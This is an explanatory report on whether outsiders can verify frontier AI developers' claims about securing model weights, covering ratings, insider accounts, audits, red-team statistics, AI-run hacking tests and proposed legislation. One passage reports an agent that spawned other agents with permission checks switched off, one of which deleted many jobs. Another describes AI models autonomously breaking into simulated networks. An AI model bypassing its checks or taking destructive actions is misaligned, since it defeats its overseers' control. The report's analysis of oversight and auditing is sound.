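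In its 2025 framework, xAI said it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" to stop a motivated non-state thief. Its claim covers roughly the same attackers as Anthropic's, but xAI described none of the measures. Giving both claims equal credit would mean crediting xAI for a single sentence without supporting details.

The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have not published safety frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). DeepSeek lets anyone download the weights of its main models, so it doesn't need to protect them from theft after release. But it still has reason to guard models in development, and outsiders know nothing about how it does so.

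### What the ratings measure

Ratings could help outsiders if the raters knew more than the public. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, graded nine AI companies. Seven experts read evidence on 37 indicators and graded each company in six areas. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind came next with a C each.

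Weight security has no indicator of its own among the 37. It is only one part of "risk treatment", which is one of four indicators in the area of safety frameworks. If all four counted equally, risk treatment would make up about 4% of the overall score. The experts could choose their own weightings, so the real share may differ, but a company could still earn the best overall grade with poor protection for its weights.

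| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |

The Future of Life Institute says it "cannot assess" what companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. It also says it has to assume that their official reports are truthful. Its evidence came mostly from public documents, plus a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Answering the survey is one of the indicators, so a company can slightly improve its grade by replying.

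SaferAI looked at security more closely but used narrower evidence. It scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, including how clearly each company defined sufficient security and how fully it described its measures. The two scores often differed. Meta got 75% for its definitions and 10% for its measures, while OpenAI got 10% and 40%. Amazon had the highest score for measures, 74%, because it filled nearly three pages with details such as the names of its encryption standards, while Anthropic scored 40% and xAI scored zero.

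A stated limitation of the study is that it checks whether companies have written commitments down, and can't show whether they keep them or whether the measures work. A company with strong security could score below one with weak security because its document is shorter.

A developer could raise its score by publishing more, without changing its defences. xAI scored 5% for risk treatment, one of the study's four equally weighted areas, and 16% overall, which put it joint eighth. If it had copied the best passage that any company had published on each risk-treatment criterion, it would have scored 54% in that area and about 28% overall, moving it up to third.

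The study also rewards ambition more than plausibility. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, got the highest score for its definition of sufficient security, 90%. The definition includes making it "highly unlikely" that even a state-sponsored group could obtain the weights. Anthropic scored below 50% on the same criterion, partly because it had not defined the security it would need for models beyond ASL-3. Yet Anthropic says no frontier developer can currently provide the protection against states that G42 describes. SaferAI also discloses that it helped G42 write its framework, which finished third overall.

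Detailed commitments still have some value, since others can hold a company to them. For example, according to the study, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results) although it had promised to share evaluation results. Outsiders could see that the model card was missing, but they could not see if a company stopped requiring a second employee to approve access to its model weights.

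SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both rate Anthropic and OpenAI highest on safety frameworks, but their agreement adds little confidence. Both relied largely on the same kind of documents, and the Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, though its own experts did the scoring.

### What insiders have reported

Employees can see security practices that outside raters can't. The best-known employee account is from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024 that he had written an internal memo in 2023 calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing weights or research secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some board members and received a formal warning for it. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, officially for leaking information, but he said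 the company had told him that the memo was a major reason.

OpenAI told the *New York Times* that Aschenbrenner's concerns had not led to his departure and that it disagreed with his description of its security. It also said it had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined. Aschenbrenner had described an incident after his memo, so the two sides may have been talking about different events. OpenAI published no evidence that would let outsiders judge whose account of its defences was right.

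William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. In July 2023, OpenAI had promised the White House that it would invest in protecting unreleased weights against outside attackers and insiders. Saunders left in early 2024 and didn't say when the weaknesses existed, so they may have predated the promise. If they persisted after it, OpenAI's practice fell well short of what a reader of the promise would have expected. Even then, OpenAI may not have broken the promise, because a company can invest in security and still have serious gaps.

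In September 2025, Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at Meta's messaging service WhatsApp, sued Meta, alleging that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data and that managers retaliated when he raised the problem. Meta replied that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims were distorted. His allegations provide little direct evidence about who can copy Meta's AI models, though similar weaknesses in controlling staff access could affect both user data and models.

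Insiders' accounts have their own biases. Someone in a dispute with a former employer may exaggerate, while satisfied security staff have little reason to go public. Accounts also go out of date. Aschenbrenner and Saunders described OpenAI as it was in 2023 and early 2024, when its models were worth far less. But many insiders may keep quiet out of fear, so a lack of complaints from a company's staff is weak evidence that its security is good. The Future of Life Institute, for example, criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that bars a former employee from disparaging it.

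### Where outsiders can compare claims with practice

The best-documented gap between a published account and actual practice comes from Anthropic and concerns misuse of its models. In February 2026 the company rated the risk of someone using them to make known biological or chemical weapons as very low. It later found that its biological filters had been off for one kind of traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. During that time, about 50,000 people working for outside vendors exchanged roughly 133 million messages and replies with the models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised its February rating to low and admitted that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

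A review of the surviving transcripts found no worrying misuse, and nothing suggests that Anthropic knew about the gap when it published the first rating. The correction shows that a sincere claim can be wrong for months and that a company will sometimes disclose its own mistake.

Accurate figures can mislead as well. In the February report, Anthropic wrote that for more than 90% of its employees, an AI supervisor checked at least 10% of their coding agents' code edits and commands. By August it had reported that an employee outside its monitoring had given an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how Anthropic noticed. Readers of the February figure could not have known that the gaps in coverage included such a sensitive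 place. ai.rud.is adds that the monitoring still doesn't cover all staff and all use of such systems.

The closest thing to an independent check on weight security is the *Financial Times* report that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Even if that report is right, it doesn't contradict what either company now publishes, because Anthropic's claim amounts to roughly SL3 without the protection against insiders, and OpenAI's statements on Astra give no level. Google's 2025 claim of SL2 also fits Thiergart's estimate that most frontier developers were then finishing that level.

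Outsiders mostly can't tell whether frontier developers' current claims about protecting their weights are true, because the claims are too vague to test, leave out the most capable attackers, or depend on facts that only the developer can see. The record doesn't show that any of these claims is false. The inside accounts make it plausible that OpenAI's practice once fell short of its promises, but they are too old and too disputed to settle how well OpenAI protects its weights today. For an investor, the most useful published claim is Anthropic's open admission that its defences are not designed to stop a determined state. None of the other five developers claims to do better.

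## Whether auditors and testers can verify resistance to a state attacker

Outside auditors and testers could settle some questions that developers' published claims leave open. If a developer promises that a second employee must approve access to its weights, an auditor who can read the access logs can check whether that happens. It is much harder to check whether the developer would keep out a foreign intelligence service, because auditors and testers would need to know what that service can do.

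### What each kind of check can establish

The certificates that companies most often show their customers involve the least testing. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. For the more demanding version, the firm examines samples of evidence to see whether the controls worked over several months. An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that a company has a system for assessing its security risks, choosing controls and reviewing them. Neither audit requires the auditor to try to break in. The company also largely decides which parts of its business are covered, so a developer could hold a valid certificate for the service its customers use even though no auditor had looked at the research machines that store its unreleased weights.

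An auditor with deep access can examine the whole company by reading internal documents and logs, interviewing staff and tracing every copy of the weights. This is a good way to find gaps between a developer's rules and what its engineers do, but it is less useful for judging whether the rules are strict enough, because experts disagree about what stops a state attacker. *AI Security Priorities* calls for research on whether different assessors reach the same conclusions and whether companies that score well have fewer incidents. Nobody has yet established either for AI developers.

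A red team is a group that a company invites to attack it as a real enemy would. *AI Security Priorities* reports that companies can generally hire red teams that imitate criminal groups and some state-level attackers, often at a high price, but that no commercial service can fully simulate the best-resourced states. The second claim is more credible because several contributors work for Irregular, which sells such tests. Companies also often underfund red teams, forbid some methods of attack, or have no way to ensure that anyone fixes what the team finds.

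A company can partly make up for its testers' limits by giving them a head start, such as an employee's login, entry to a building, full knowledge of the system's design, or the access that an undiscovered software flaw would provide. If the testers still can't reach the weights, that is some evidence that attackers who got that far by methods the testers don't have would also fail.

A government team could use intelligence about how foreign states attack, so its tests should be more realistic. But it might hold back its best methods, since using them on a company's network could expose them. Investors would also have to trust the team's verdict without seeing the evidence for it.

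| Check | What a good result shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 or ISO 27001 | The company manages ordinary security risks in the areas covered | Whether the check covered the weights, and whether the controls would stop a skilled attacker |
| Audit with deep access | The developer does what it claims to do | Whether that is enough |
| Attack by hired testers | These testers failed with the time and permissions they had | Whether a better-equipped attacker would fail |
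| Attack by a government team | A team that knows real state methods failed | Whether a state with other methods would fail |

### How much a failed attack proves

Suppose testers attack a developer ten times and fail every time. If the attacks are independent and each has a chance p of succeeding, the chance of ten failures is (1 − p)^10, which equals 5% when p is about 26%. Ten failures therefore rule out only success rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. A developer that would lose its weights to one attack in four would pass such a test about 6% of the time.

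Lower limits require many more attacks:

| Highest success rate still plausible | Failed attacks needed |
|---|---|
| 26% | 10 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

A thorough red-team exercise can take months, so no developer will commission 299 of them. The attacks must also be independent, because ten attempts by one team along the same routes may reveal little more than one.

Tests distinguish weak security from strong much better than quiet years do. In the earlier example, a state's attack succeeded 80% of the time against a weakly secured developer and 10% of the time against a strongly secured one. If testers were as good as that state, they would have a 0.8% chance of failing three times in a row against the weak developer and a 73% chance against the strong one. After three failures, an observer who started with even odds could be about 99% sure the developer was strong. Ten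 years without news of a theft raised the same observer's confidence only to 53.5%.

Those figures assume that the testers are as capable as the state. Suppose instead that hired testers succeed 20% of the time against the weak developer and 1% of the time against the strong one. Three failures would then raise the observer's confidence only to about 65%. If the state has a method that the testers lack entirely, their failures are no evidence of how well the developer would resist that method.

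Even these weaker testers could greatly improve developers' incentives if developers had to publish the results. With one test a year, the weak developer would have a 20% chance of publicly failing and the strong one a 1% chance, an exposure gap of 19 percentage points. A penalty of about $5.3 billion would then be enough to justify spending $1 billion a year on security, compared with $71 billion when developers were exposed only by thefts, one in five of which became public. Investors would probably punish a failed test less than a theft, especially if the developer quickly fixed the flaw, but the required penalty is also far smaller.

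### When companies pay their own checkers

All this assumes that auditors and testers look carefully and report what they find. Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors and testers, who may lose business if they are strict.

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. Edelman compared about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised. Its software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed any programs the site offered to check them for spyware.

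| Websites | Number | Share that were untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |

These percentages are lower than the ones Anderson and Moore quoted from Edelman's work, but sites with the TRUSTe seal were still more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites hold it more often than untrustworthy ones. Only 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who saw it should have trusted the site slightly less. The pattern held when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or email sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests.

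TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. It charged up to $7,999 a year for a certificate and earned nothing when it refused one. In ten years it reportedly revoked two certificates, and it concluded that none of 3,416 complaints required a site to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a certificate and that every successful one had to make changes first. Both sides could be right, because TRUSTe's rules covered privacy policies and didn't forbid the spyware and heavy emailing that SiteAdvisor measured. But visitors seem to have taken the seal as a general sign of good conduct. Investors could make a similar mistake by taking a SOC 2 report as evidence that a developer's weights are safe from spies.

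BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, and its members did slightly better than other sites, although the difference could be due to chance. But its checks were slow. It issued only 631 certificates and later closed the programme to new applicants. Slow checks would matter less for frontier developers, since there are so few of them.

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories that hired auditors to measure their pollution three times a year. The factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly. Many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their auditing businesses because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit, much as owners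 of good used cars leave the market in Akerlof's model. This happened despite rules that required auditors to have relevant degrees and regular recertification, limited each team to 15 plants, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

The researchers and the state's pollution regulator then ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants. They left 240 under the old rules and randomly chose 233 for a new system with four changes:

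- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers repeated the measurements from 20% of the auditors' visits.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned more.

The results appear in a later summary, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually did. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more accurate under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people. The plants responded by cutting pollution, and the dirtiest cut the most. The state government adopted the reforms in 2015.

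In another part of the experiment, Duflo and colleagues raised government inspections at some plants from two to four a year. A preliminary analysis found no clear effect on pollution, which the researchers attributed to the many steps between an inspection and a penalty. More frequent checks of AI developers might also achieve little if those that failed faced no consequences.

A regulator or an industry fund could choose and pay developers' auditors in the same way. The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, so copying only one of them might not work. It also relied on engineers measuring the same chimney again a few days later. A second auditor could recheck how long a developer keeps its logs, but nobody has an instrument that measures resistance to a foreign intelligence service.

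### A proposal for four levels of audit

In January 2026, Brundage and others proposed a system of audits for frontier developers. They defined four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far outsiders can rely on an audit's conclusions:

| Level | Length | Access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | One AI system and limited internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
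| AAL-2 | Months | Internal documents, past incidents and staff interviews | Problems outside the areas sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Any system, process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

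The proposal treated AAL-1 as achievable immediately and AAL-2 by mid-2026. AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

An assurance level describes how much confidence an audit's findings deserve, while a security level describes how capable an attacker the developer can resist. Investors would need both to compare developers, since an AAL-1 audit could tentatively suggest that one developer had reached SL4 while an AAL-4 audit found with great confidence that another had reached only SL2.

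The proposal recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-1 would do little to reveal hidden security quality, because auditors at that level largely accept what the company tells them. They might also examine a well-protected public service and miss weaker protection around the machines that train models and store weights. AAL-2 would be more useful because auditors would compare stated policies with practice in the areas they sampled, but they would not check the rest.

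From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit, as in Gujarat. AAL-4 would probably also need government involvement, partly to give auditors access to national security information. Even several million dollars a year for audits is less than 1% of the $1 billion that strong security costs in the earlier examples, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Developers are more likely to object to showing outsiders their secrets. The proposal would let auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refused access without good reason, although a well-secured developer may have an honest reason to refuse.

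### Who would make developers submit to checks

Auditors can examine only the developers that let them in. Mitch and colleagues studied seven US security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and then compared four approaches for AI:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
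| Authorisation to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments rather than measurements, but they are plausible given how each approach would check compliance. Under government-enforced standards, officials would inspect developers in person and try to break into their systems. To sell to the federal government or get industry certification, developers would undergo regular vulnerability scans and periodic audits by outside firms. Scans mostly find known flaws, which a state's best teams don't need to break in. Self-regulation could also give developers access to government testers, but developers wouldn't have to use them.

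The two opt-in regimes also share a weakness with TRUSTe. Developers can stay away if the standard is demanding, so the organisers have reason to lower it. Mitch and colleagues rate federal authorisation above industry certification because a developer that wants federal contracts badly enough would accept stricter checks.

### Cheap attack tests run by AI

AI models can now carry out some attacks for a tiny fraction of the cost of a human red team. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, tests AI models on simulated company networks. Its report of December 1, 2026 covers its hardest network so far, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a technical fault stopped its twelfth, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2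 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. At that price, the 59 failed attacks needed to rule out success rates above 5% would cost about $10,000, a thirtieth of the price of the cheapest audit in the January proposal. Models have improved quickly. AISI found that in April the best model had completed only three of ten attempts on an easier network.

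Fifty-nine attempts by one model may be cheap, but they aren't necessarily independent, because a model that overlooks some kind of flaw may overlook it every time. An attacker with a different model or a human expert could still find it. Such a test also can't show whether an employee would accept a bribe.

The simulation was also easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching, that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, and that a setup error gave it a head start. Real networks have staff and software that respond to alarms. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges but none of the elite ones in a separate set of tests using real software and hardware. Withstanding such a model would therefore show little about a developer's resistance to a state's best team, but failing to withstand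 it would be a serious problem, because an attacker might soon be able to do the same for a few hundred dollars. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's cyber security agency has said organisations must reassess their resilience now.

Models can already help defenders check real systems. In a two-week exercise, staff at AISI used several models to look for configuration errors in a test copy of their own research platform. They found and fixed several real errors. OpenAI said it had increased testing of its security controls before releasing Astra.

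Cheap tests make it harder for a developer to claim that it doesn't know how secure it is. In Dye's model, a company can hide bad news only while investors think it may have no news. A developer that owns one of the world's best hacking models can't easily claim not to know how its network would hold up against that model, so investors could ask for the result and assume the worst if they got no answer. The developer could still plausibly claim not to know how its network would hold up against a state.

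Low prices also make it easier to run many tests and publish only the best results, so an independent body might have to run the tests. Running a hacking model near real systems can also be dangerous, as the misconfigured tests at Irregular showed.

### Machine-checked proofs

Even if every attack that testers try fails, another might succeed. A mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of attacks. In formal verification, someone states a property that a program should have, such as never reading memory it shouldn't, and proves that the program has it for every permitted input. A separate program then checks each step of the proof.

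Such proofs used to take experts years. Those for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. Theorem was Anthropic's partner on the project.

Proofs suit a market with hidden quality because nobody has to trust the seller. Anyone with the code, the stated property and a proof checker can confirm the result, much as a buyer can weigh the diamond in Grossman's example. A developer could publish proofs about the software that protects its weights. If the developer wanted to keep the code secret, it could let an auditor run the checker instead.

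A proof covers only what it states. One of the October proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a particular library can't crash with a memory error, on inputs up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of flaw. Even a perfect proof about a developer's software would not stop a thief who bribed an employee or tampered with a chip. Outsiders would also need evidence that the developer was running the version the proof covers.

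Special hardware could provide some of that evidence. *AI Security Priorities* describes a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store a model's weights and run the model without ever releasing them. Because the device would do little else, engineers might be able to prove more about it than about an ordinary chip. It could also give outsiders cryptographic evidence that it was genuine and correctly configured. Long after an auditor had left, a developer could then show that this protection was still in place, which would help with the problem of hidden action. The device is probably several years from production. Leading firms estimate that making hardware resist tampering by the most capable states would take 18 months to four years. Even with the device in place, an attacker could imitate the model by collecting its outputs.

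### Audits so far and the bills in Congress

Outside checks of frontier developers have mostly examined how models behave. The January proposal classed a review by METR, an independent evaluator, of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from its models as one of the first AAL-1 audits. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models. But in the proposal's December 2025 survey of the field, most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users, and few assessments looked at how a company was run.

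Anthropic says RAND saw none of its internal systems. If that is right, the security assessments behind the *Financial Times* report were done without deep access. Assessors without such access can judge a developer's plans and public documents, but they can't look for stray copies of the weights or check whether anyone responds to alarms.

Evaluators who worked permanently inside a developer could see more of its everyday conduct. *AI Security Priorities* suggests following the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every operating nuclear reactor. Resident inspectors would be harder to mislead than visitors, because a developer would have to keep up the deception every day. But they might grow too friendly with the people they inspect, so the paper also recommends rotating assessors.

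Three major proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. One of them would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three had become law by December 4, 2026, according to the publication Transformer.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That would give officials leverage at release, but a thief can steal a model's weights months earlier, while the developer is still testing it.

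The proposal for the embedded evaluators is in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The evaluators could help verify security if their duties covered the company's own networks as well as its models, and if they had the skills and intelligence to test those networks as a state would. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but this would not seem to cover a spy's deliberate use of a stolen model to attack someone. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028.
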